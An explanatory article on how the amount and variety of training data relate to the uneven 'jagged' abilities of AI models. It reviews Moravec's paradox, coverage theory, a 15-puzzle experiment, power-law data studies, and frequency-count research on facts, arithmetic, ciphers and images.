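# Training-data coverage and uneven capability in AI models

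## What models are trained on and what "uneven" means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, to which developers often add images, sound and video. Their strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that reaches research level. That same month, the best model on ClockBench, a test of telling the time from pictures of clock faces, read two thirds of the faces correctly, compared with nine in ten for people, as Illingworth reported in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The ClockBench score belongs to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two scores come from different models. Comparisons between mathematics and clock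 reading are still common. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses olympiad mathematics and clock reading to illustrate what researchers call "jagged intelligence".

The training data is an obvious possible cause. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* reports two hypotheses of this kind, that the data contains too few pictures of clocks and that words describe a clock face poorly. Judging them, and the wider idea that models are strong where they have plenty of good data and weak where they have little, requires knowing something about how training works.

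### How a model learns from its data

A language model operates on tokens, the units that software cuts a text into before the model processes it. In English, a token is often a word or part of one, but a token can be any symbol. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a language of 17 tokens for the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Fifteen tokens stand for the tiles, one for the empty square and one for the full stop that ends a solution. Each sentence starts with sixteen tokens that give the starting position, and each token after that names the tile to move, so a model that predicts the next token is in effect predicting the next move.

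Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and consists of this kind of prediction on a huge scale. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a single step in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "expected" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to make the actual next word a little more probable. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. At *p* = 0.5 the error is about 0.69, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection. The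 procedure doesn't specifically target facts, grammar or arithmetic, so a model learns them only to the extent that they help it predict the text.

Because the error is an average over the collection, the collection's contents matter. The training distribution is how often each kind of content occurs in the collection. Coverage is the quantity and variety of its material on a particular subject or skill. A collection can have many examples of something but little variety among them. For example, advertisers nearly always photograph watches with the hands set to 10:10, because buyers find them more attractive that way. A million such photographs would teach a model a lot about watches but very little about other positions of the hands.

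*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) looked for this effect by asking 52 image-generation models for pictures of three clocks. When the request gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of images. When it asked in digits for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models in the sample got all three right in only 34% of images. Supplying a drawn reference dial, with the hand positions in words, raised that to 75%. The evidence about training data is indirect, because Cazzaniga measured the generated images and named the training photographs as the likely cause. But an error this specific is hard to explain otherwise. The gain from the reference dial also suggests that many of these models can draw other times, and that the skewed data gives them a strong default more than an inability.

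A few topics fill millions of pages in a training collection, while most facts, words and situations appear only a handful of times each. Researchers call these rare items the long tail. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, described the effect on programming in an interview that Simon Willison excerpted on his weblog. He said coding models are very good at boilerplate, the routine code that programmers copy from project to project, because the training sets contain many examples of it. He found them much less useful on nanochat, a project of his own with little similar code on the internet. This is one programmer's experience, but it illustrates how uneven training data could lead to uneven capability.

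*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for each parameter. Karpathy thinks such a model keeps only a "hazy recollection" of its training text. Mowshowitz doubts that the compression is quite so drastic, since most tokens add little new information.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything that developers do to it afterwards. Workers compare several answers to a request and pick the best, and developers train the model on those preferences. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through thousands of problems and gets a reward for each right answer, making it more likely to use the methods that worked. The technique suits mathematics and programming especially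 well, because a computer can check the result.

Many current models are also multimodal, meaning that they take in images, video or sound as well as text. A vision encoder first turns a picture into numbers the language part can use. It typically divides the picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each, in the same form as the numbers that stand for a word. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a blogger's notes, describes a system that operates a computer this way. The encoder converts a screenshot into tokens, the model outputs a line of text such as click(x=3, y=2), and other software carries out the click. If the encoder drops a detail, such as the exact angle of a clock hand, the language part can't recover it from that encoding and can only guess based on what is usual.

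### What people write down and what they leave out

Mitchell lists web pages, books and transcripts of online videos among the sources of training text, and The Indian Express adds Wikipedia articles, news stories and computer programs. Multimodal models also learn from video and captioned pictures. Outsiders do not know how much of the leading models' training data comes from each source. Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent, and only the developers can answer questions about the data.

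Recordings of physical action are far scarcer than text or photographs, which people post online to communicate and companies can collect afterwards. A useful record of someone threading a needle would need to include the movement of each joint and the force of each finger as well as the picture. To produce one, someone has to fit sensors or steer a robot through the task. Ordinary video is plentiful and shows the motion, but it doesn't record force or touch.

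According to The Indian Express, the internet records what people do in the digital world and holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical one. Some activities, such as writing proofs and programs, are nearly all text, so a model can train on the finished work, though seldom on the failed attempts. A model trained on repair manuals learns from descriptions of repairs, not from the repairs themselves.

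People also tend to leave out what everybody knows, which linguists and computer scientists call reporting bias. Hardly anyone writes that a car must be at the garage before a mechanic can work on it. The Indian Express reports that a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Reporting bias could explain their answer, but so could the large amount of written advice that recommends walking short distances.

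Other knowledge is not written down because the people who have it cannot put it into words. Illingworth quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who called it tacit knowledge: "We can know more than we can tell." A good cyclist cannot write instructions that would be enough for a beginner to ride a bike. In Illingworth's own example, Claude advised him to open a chat server for his readers and called it low maintenance. He rejected the plan on a feeling that came from twenty years of running communities, and worked out the numbers only afterwards.

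Text contains information about the physical world. Mitchell, who is sceptical of the models, accepts that language at this scale captures an enormous amount about it. How much models can learn about objects and bodies from descriptions alone is an empirical question.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Researchers noticed that computers had uneven abilities long before anyone trained a model on the internet. In *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) described what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems by 1965. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected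 such programs to cameras and robot arms, and the best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it. Moravec argued that they failed to notice this because everyone shares the older skills, and until recently nothing else could compete with humans at reasoning.

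The programs that Moravec had in mind followed rules that people wrote by hand, so training data cannot have caused the gap he described, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations based on data alone. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tries to combine the evolutionary explanation with one based on data. He finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The genome is also much too small to hold a ready-made brain. By his figures, it holds about 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's connections would take some 100 terabytes. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's layout and learning methods, and each person learns the rest in one lifetime. On this view, the brain has better learning methods than current AI for skills that are both old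 and valuable to survival, and AI compensates with far more data where that data exists. Erdil expects machines to master a task early if evolution has done little to optimise people for it and developers can supply much more data than a person meets in a lifetime. This account is speculative, as he acknowledges.

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that the paradox exists. He says no one has sampled tasks and plotted how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and countless others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these uninteresting and discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ, so difficulty for one appears to go with ease for the other. He adds that object recognition was a stock example of the paradox until the deep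 learning breakthrough around 2012. This is a strong criticism of the paradox as a rule for forecasting, but a weaker one of the narrower observation that particular machines have reasoned well and handled blocks badly.

The word "jagged" came later. O'Toole (2026) traced its history in *Phrase*, for the mailing list of the American Dialect Society. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on their field experiment with office workers. They meant that AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own. Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, pointed him to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

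The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. The frontier is about workers, who can't reliably judge whether AI can do a task by how difficult it seems. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy was comparing models with people. He wrote that many human abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. His examples of uneven ability in models, all from 2024, included a model that said 9.11 was larger than 9.9, and models that could identify thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. He did not consider these failures fundamental, and thought better post-training would do much to remove them.

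### Uneven compared with whom

The scores of 98% and two thirds from the opening become informative when compared with people's results. Most adults can read a clock but would solve none of the FrontierMath problems. Without that comparison, the gap between the scores could just mean that one test is harder than the other.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define jaggedness relative to human abilities, which they note are also uneven, both in individuals and in averages over many people. A model counts as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population, or if it is better or worse than people by the same margin everywhere. It is jagged only if it departs from the human pattern, and the paper proposes an index that reduces this departure to one number.

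The definition leaves open several choices that affect whether a model counts as uneven. A model that solves olympiad problems does far better than the average adult but about as well as an olympiad contestant, so the same score can be a peak in the first comparison and not in the second. The result also depends on whether tools are allowed. Morris and colleagues compare models and people without tools, although in practice both use calculators and search engines. Someone also has to choose which tasks to include, which raises Narayanan's complaint about selection again.

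Measuring against people has a further consequence. A gap between two profiles can come from either side, so a full explanation has to cover why people find clocks easy as well as why models find them hard. Moravec's argument is mostly about the human side. For the side of the models, researchers have put forward four main explanations, and a single weakness may have more than one of these causes:

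- Data coverage: models do well at what their training data contains in quantity and variety and badly at what it lacks, so supplying the missing data should remove the weakness.
- Architecture and tokenisation: the design of the network, or the way software cuts words and pictures into tokens, discards or blurs something the task requires, such as the letters inside a word, and more data of the same kind helps only slowly if at all.
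- Post-training: developers reward models most on tasks with checkable answers and so raise some abilities far above the rest, a possibility that Morris and colleagues mention for reinforcement learning in particular.
- Missing interaction with the world: people learn by acting and seeing what happens, as Mitchell stresses in The Yale Review, and a model that only receives recordings of other people's actions may lack something that no amount of recording supplies.

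## Why theory predicts strength where data is dense

Of the four explanations, data coverage has the simplest argument behind it. Pretraining reduces the average error over all the tokens in a collection. Sort the tokens into groups by content, such as recipes, Python programs and captions of clock photographs, and the average splits into one term per group:

*L* = *s*₁*L*₁ + *s*₂*L*₂ + … + *s*ₘ*L*ₘ

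Here *L* is the average error over the whole collection, *L*₁ is the average error on the first group, and *s*₁ is that group's share of the tokens. The shares add up to 1. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds however one sorts the tokens.

The training program adjusts the parameters by following the gradient, which lists how much *L* changes for a small change in each parameter. The gradient splits in the same way as the average, so other things equal, a group with a tenth of the tokens has a hundred times as much influence on the parameters as a group with a thousandth.

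### How much a rare skill counts

Suppose a skill makes up one ten-millionth of a collection of 15 trillion tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens, or roughly fifteen novels, which would be plenty for a person to learn from. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.5 throughout this material, the error there falls by about 3.9, but the average error over the collection falls by only 0.00000039. An improvement of 0.000039 on a subject with 1% of the tokens would reduce the average by the same amount.

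When a skill makes up a small share of the training data, a model mostly learns it later rather than not at all, since a large enough model can reduce its error on everything. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which skills are independent and the error is a squared difference. If one skill is ten times as common as another, then by the time the error on the common skill has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error on the rare one is still at 63%.

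The benefit of learning the next skill also shrinks. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), the frequency of the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to *k* to the power −(α+1), and the model learns the skills from most to least common. Learning the *k*-th skill removes about α/*k* of the remaining error. With α = 1, the tenth skill removes about a tenth of the remaining error, and the thousandth removes about a thousandth.

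Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the overall learning curve from how often different situations occur. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially, so each equal amount of added experience removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If their frequencies follow a power law with exponent *a*, the error falls as a power law with exponent *a*/(*a*+1). For *a* = 1 the exponent is one half, so halving the error takes four times as much total experience. This is a reason to expect models to stay weak on rare situations even when their training datasets are very large.

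The order in which models learn depends on difficulty as well as frequency. In experiments on an artificial task with graded levels of difficulty, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learned the easier levels first even when all levels were equally common. The structure of the material matters too. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies data generated by a hierarchy of grammar-like rules. For classification tasks, the frequencies of the rules determine the exponent of the learning curve, but the hierarchy multiplies the whole curve by a large constant. Two subjects with equal shares of the training data could therefore need very different amounts of data.

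### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest boards

Bhatia's experiment with the 15 puzzle is useful here because one can calculate a skill's exact share of the training data, which nobody knows for most skills in real collections. He chose a million starting boards at random, had a conventional solving program (the "teacher") write out a solution to each, and trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, only on these solutions.

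The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, solved two others by a different route, and failed two. Memorisation can't explain this, because there are over ten trillion possible boards and the model had trained on a million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It played a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed the same way on an already solved board, where the right answer was to do nothing. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so they were not guesses.

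He attributes the weakness to the training distribution. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and most take at least 30 moves to solve. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there is roughly a 70% chance that the million random boards used for training included none. A test on 3,000 random boards would almost certainly miss the weakness too. Even if the model failed on every board this close to the solution, its average score on random boards would fall by only about 0.00003 percentage points.

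The model in the experiment solved scrambled test boards it had not been trained on, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its failures. It generalised well where its training examples were dense and badly elsewhere. Bhatia points out that this is the reverse of how people learn, since a person who can solve a scrambled board can certainly finish one that needs a single move.

Every board also had the same chance of selection, so the data was even in that sense. It was uneven only when grouped by distance from the solution. Data is balanced only with respect to a particular way of grouping it, and a different grouping can reveal a gap.

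Every training solution passes through a board one move from solved, so the model had processed such positions a million times, but always at the end of a long sequence and almost certainly never as the sixteen tokens that open one. Whether the data "contained" the easy board depends on whether the model can recognise the same position in both forms. A program given a fresh picture of the board after every move would have had a million examples of the last step. This is therefore a failure of coverage, but the data format and system design helped determine what counted as covered.

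Bhatia's model had no vision encoder and no post-training, so neither can have caused the failure. But it had no other text to learn from. A large language model is also trained on explanations of puzzles, and could perhaps learn from those that a solved board needs no moves.

### Why a low average can hide a gap

The puzzle model had a very low average error but failed completely on some inputs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that is more sensitive to such failures than the average. The researchers wanted to know why a model with lower pretraining error does not always perform better after post-training.

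Their analysis centres on a method called Best-of-N, in which a model writes *N* answers to a prompt and a checker picks the best one. This works only if the model gives good answers enough probability for one to turn up within *N* attempts. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(*y*|*x*) / π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N* ]

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response drawn from the data, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of that response in the data, and π̂(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives it. In words, it is the fraction of responses to which the model gives a probability at least *N* times too small. Lower is better. If a certain proof is the response to one prompt in ten in the data but the model produces it one time in a thousand, the ratio is 100. The model then misses the proof at *N* = 50 but not at *N* = 200.

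The coverage profile compares a trained model with its data, whereas "coverage" usually describes the data alone. Chen and colleagues assume that the data contains good answers to the task with some minimum probability, and they see little hope for next-token prediction otherwise. Their theory describes how well a model learns what is in the data and has little bearing on skills that the data lacks.

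Two imaginary models show the difference between the coverage profile and the average. A model's excess error on a response is the logarithm of the ratio in the definition. The first model has an excess error of 0.1 on every response, so it gives each one about 10% too little probability. The second has no excess error on 99% of responses and an excess error of 10 on the other 1%, so it gives each of those a probability about 22,000 times too low. Both models have an average excess error of 0.1, but at *N* = 100 the coverage profile is zero for the first and 1% for the second. The second model will almost never produce the responses in that 1% in a hundred attempts.

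A low average limits the damage somewhat. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile is at most the average excess error of a whole response divided by (log *N* − 1). But errors add up over a long answer. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens, and at *N* = 1,000 the bound then ensures only that the model misses at most about 85% of responses. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the average kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large *N*, the profile was the better predictor of success.

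The paper's main theorem is more encouraging. Under certain assumptions, next-token prediction improves the coverage profile faster than it reduces the average error, and without the penalty for long answers. Pretraining is therefore a better foundation for post-training than the average error alone would suggest.

However, the coverage profile also gives rare content little weight, because it is itself a fraction of the training distribution. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an event so rare that it probably does not appear in the data. The model may then give the event a probability of zero, which makes the average excess error infinite but raises the coverage profile only by the event's tiny probability. Similarly, failing every nearly solved board would add at most about one three-millionth to the profile of Bhatia's model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory needs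 an extra term for the mismatch if users ask about rare things more often than those things appear in the data.

### Where the training effort goes

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to build a theory of jaggedness itself on the idea that training effort is limited. They describe each capability *i* by a score *C*ᵢ that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. An update to the parameters raises a score to the extent that it points in the direction in which that score increases. The "energy share" of a capability, which has nothing to do with electricity, is

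*E*ᵢ = |⟨∇*C*ᵢ, *g*⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇*C*ⱼ, *g*⟩|

where *g* is the gradient of the training error and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. Jaggedness is the variance of the gains that the capabilities make over training. Three gains of 10 points each have a jaggedness of zero, while gains of 25, 4 and 1 have the same total and a jaggedness of 114.

The central theorem gives a minimum level of jaggedness when energy stays concentrated on a few capabilities. A second theorem shows that giving more of a fixed training budget to one capability lowers the gains the theory can guarantee for the rest, unless the capabilities share structure.

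The central theorem is weaker than it looks. Shu and Wei assume that each capability's gain lies between α and β times the energy it has received, which is already close to the conclusion. The stated minimum also doesn't follow unless α equals β. Suppose one capability gains two points per unit of energy and another gains one. Giving one unit to the first and two to the second produces equal gains from unequal energy. The scores are also a matter of choice, as Shu and Wei accept. Their definition, unlike Google DeepMind's, includes no comparison with people.

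The theory is more useful for distinguishing the amount of data on a subject from the amount of training signal for a skill. Shu and Wei split the training error into a large part that depends on short-range prediction and a small part that depends on long-range structure. A skill that affects only the small part improves slowly. For example, a collection may contain millions of novels, but only a few words in each depend on remembering a detail from ten chapters earlier, so that skill gets very little training signal even though the subject has excellent coverage.

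Shu and Wei predict that adding data and parameters while keeping the same narrow objective will raise scores but leave much of the unevenness in place, and that extra objectives aimed at neglected skills will help. The paper contains no experiments, so these are hypotheses.

### When uneven data helps

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, found that evening out the groups' shares of the data can worsen performance when a task combines several skills, even though it is an obvious remedy if each group counts according to its share.

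In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 600 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems with four operations, such as adding 3 or multiplying by 2, and required it to answer without intermediate steps. In one version of the data, all operations were equally common. In the other, they followed a power law, in which the tenth most common operation appeared a tenth as often as the most common. The model trained on the power-law data did better, even though the test used all operations equally, which ought to have favoured the even data.

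The result was starker on a harder task, where the model had to work out the combined effect of several successive reorderings of five objects, with 120 orderings possible. It learned this almost perfectly from power-law data but failed to learn it from uniform data. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues chose at random which items would be common, so the advantage of power-law data did not come from making the easy items frequent.

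A simplified task helps explain this. It has *d* skills, each with a hidden value of +1 or −1. Each example shows *k* skills and the product of their values, and the model must work out each skill's value from such examples. The training signal for a skill is roughly proportional to its frequency times *A* to the power *k*−1, where *A* measures how well the model's current guesses agree with the true values, weighted by frequency.

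The guesses are random at the start, so with 1,000 equally common skills, right and wrong guesses nearly cancel and *A* is about 0.03. For products of eight skills, the seventh power of *A* is about 3 in 100 billion, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Under a power law, a few common skills dominate *A*, so it is much larger. The model learns those skills first, which raises *A* and strengthens the signal for every rare skill.

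Wang and colleagues prove that gradient-based training on uniform data needs on the order of *d* to the power *k*/2 examples, or a comparable amount of computation. If the data follow a power law with exponent α greater than 1, about *d* to the power 2α examples are enough. With 1,000 skills (*d*), products of eight skills (*k*) and α = 1.5, and ignoring constants, training takes a billion examples on power-law data, compared with a trillion on uniform data.

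The rare skills were still the last to reach high accuracy, and a steeper power law sped up the common skills but slowed the rare ones. The result applies to combining skills without writing out the steps, and all the tasks were synthetic, as Wang and colleagues note. But it is a strong counterexample to the assumption that flatter data is always better. *Physics of Skill Learning* raises a more practical objection to giving rare content extra weight. Rare tokens include noise that no model can predict, and emphasising them late in training can stop the model from settling.

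### How far skills transfer

Common skills helped rare ones in these experiments because both contributed to the same answers. The equation for the average error does not show such effects. It gives each group a separate term, but all the groups share one set of parameters, so an update that reduces the error on one group also changes the error on the others. For a small update of size η, the error on group *g* changes by about

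Δ*L*_g ≈ −η (*s*₁*c*_g1 + *s*₂*c*_g2 + … + *s*ₘ*c*_gm)

where *c*_gh measures how far the gradients of groups *g* and *h* point the same way. If all the gradients have length 1, it runs from −1 to 1, and a group's overlap with itself is 1.

In the earlier example, the skill's own data makes up one ten-millionth of the tokens and contributes 0.0000001 to the sum. A group with 10% of the tokens and an overlap of 0.00001 with the skill contributes ten times as much. If the overlap were −0.00001, the group would more than cancel what the skill's own data teaches. A rare skill may therefore depend far more on its relation to common material than on its own frequency. Shu and Wei include a similar term, which they call coupling, but do not estimate it for any real model. *Physics of Skill Learning* assumes that skills are independent, so its formula omits the term.

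A separate paper, also called *The Coverage Principle* (2025), offers some theory on where transfer stops. It studies questions that chain two facts together, such as who taught a person's instructor. It finds that the data needed to generalise to new chains grows at least as fast as the square of the number of items, so doubling the items requires at least four times the data. Training the models on written-out intermediate steps reduced this requirement, but making them 20 times larger did not.

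The uncertainty about transfer makes the coverage explanation hard to refute. Before the experiment, most people would have guessed that a model trained on hard puzzles could solve easy ones. After the model failed, researchers could call the easy boards "out of distribution" and count the result as evidence for the theory. Had the model solved them, researchers could have credited transfer and kept the same theory. To test the explanation fairly, researchers have to either measure coverage before they know where a model fails, for instance by counting how often facts occur in a corpus, or change the data and keep everything else fixed.

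## What counting the contents of training data shows

Several research groups have measured coverage separately from the failures it is supposed to explain. They take a set of questions or pictures, count how often the relevant fact, number, phrase or object occurs in a training corpus, and compare the counts with a model's accuracy. The counts range from one to many millions, so researchers usually group the test items into bins, such as 10 to 100 occurrences and 100 to 1,000, and calculate each bin's average accuracy.

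A proper count requires a public training corpus. Most models with public corpora are small or several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current products perform. The shape of the relationship between frequency and accuracy is more likely to hold for current products.

### Facts and the documents that mention them

Writers can state the same fact in many ways, so it is hard to count how often a fact appears in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted documents that mentioned two relevant names. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Their software recognised different forms of each name and took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

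They then asked several families of open models trivia questions. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the corpus had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it had about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. The pairing of the two names mattered. When a question's two names rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

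Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data. It barely changed on questions that had few, because neither version could answer those.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM family, the paper estimates that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (Its introduction gives a quadrillion.) A second family, GPT-Neo, showed a similar trend, but the size needed varied with the models and the questions, so neither figure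 is of much use as a precise forecast. The paper also concludes, on stronger grounds, that more text of the same kind would not help much. The number of relevant documents per question was very similar across five separately collected corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in the others.

Newer work finds the same pattern with more exceptions. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, Karpathy's small open model, and counted only documents in which a second language model had confirmed the answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high for frequent answers as for rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025) followed individual facts through training by comparing saved copies of a model 20,000 steps apart. Between one copy and the next, models learned 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared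 more than a thousand times. Frequency therefore predicts what a model knows much better across a large group of facts than for any single fact.

### Arithmetic and ciphers

A rare fact is something a model can hardly be expected to know. Arithmetic is a harder case for the models, because someone who can multiply can multiply any two numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and counted every whole number of up to six digits in its 800-gigabyte corpus. They defined a performance gap:

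Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right on average, and the gap was 78 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. On addition problems, it averaged 88% and the gap was 17 points. The gap almost vanished for converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end.

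The "rare" numbers in this test still occur millions of times in the corpus, so GPT-J had plenty of examples of them. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. This probably accounts for some of the 78 points, but hardly for the difference between 24 and 23.

Models that solve research-level mathematics can presumably multiply 23 by 18 easily, but newer models still depend on frequency early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports on the open model OLMo-2 1B, which was trained from scratch and tested every 200 steps on comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger area. Over the first thousand steps, a rule based on how frequent the names are best explained the model's answers. According to the title, this is one of several phases that the model passes through.

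In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training task to predict where models should fail. A system built to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even when the task doesn't depend on likelihood. Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a well-known internet convention and over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, though the two are equally difficult. GPT-4 decoded one sentence perfectly at a shift of 13, but at a shift of 12 it incorrectly decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

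| Task given to GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, common or likely | Accuracy, rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | How common the variant of the game is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a shift cipher | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

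OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret, so the researchers estimated these frequencies from other text. But they made their predictions before testing the model, so they were not explaining its failures after the fact.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group repeated several of the tests on o1-preview. This was OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Accuracy mostly stopped depending on how rare the task was. For example, o1-preview made acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately (99.9%) as from the first (100%), though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all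 began with *i*, the model was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports failures on nonsense words in a later cipher test of reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its message, although its written reasoning repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English." It then failed at encoding.

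Reasoning training evidently removes much of the drop in performance on rare tasks, using more computation to do so, but less of the drop on unlikely answers. Some of the remaining drop may not be unique to models, since a person decoding a message by hand would also catch a slip more easily in a sensible sentence than in a string of random words.

### Pictures and captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did a similar count for images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Developers often call models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, "zero-shot" because they can recognise categories that nobody specifically trained them on. The researchers suspected that the training data contained most of these categories anyway. They counted 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, in five collections of captioned images, the largest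 with about 400 million. They counted an image for a concept only if the concept was in the caption and a tagging program also found it in the picture, because captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*

Here *f* is the number of matching images, and *b* is the number of points gained each time *f* grows tenfold. If *b* is 10, the 10-point gain from 100 images to 1,000 requires 900 new images. The next 10 points need 9,000 more, and the 10 after that need 90,000. Steady improvement on a concept therefore requires exponential growth in data. The formula can only hold over a limited range because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Some of the curves also dip slightly for the most frequent concepts.

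One objection is that the training set is also more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures for frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million captioned images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and repeated the analysis with a model trained on the rest. Performance changed drastically, but frequency still predicted which concepts the model did well on. The evidence is weaker for image generators because the main measure is an automatic score for how attractive the pictures look, which is a poor measure of whether they show the right thing. However, the paper reports similar trends for other measures and for human ratings.

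*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same straight line for the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, after counting category names in 400 million captions. Some frequent categories fell well below the line, however. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports lower accuracy on emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness, and a similar correlation in several languages. It used the words' frequency in general use, which is a less direct measure of what the training data contains than a count of that data.

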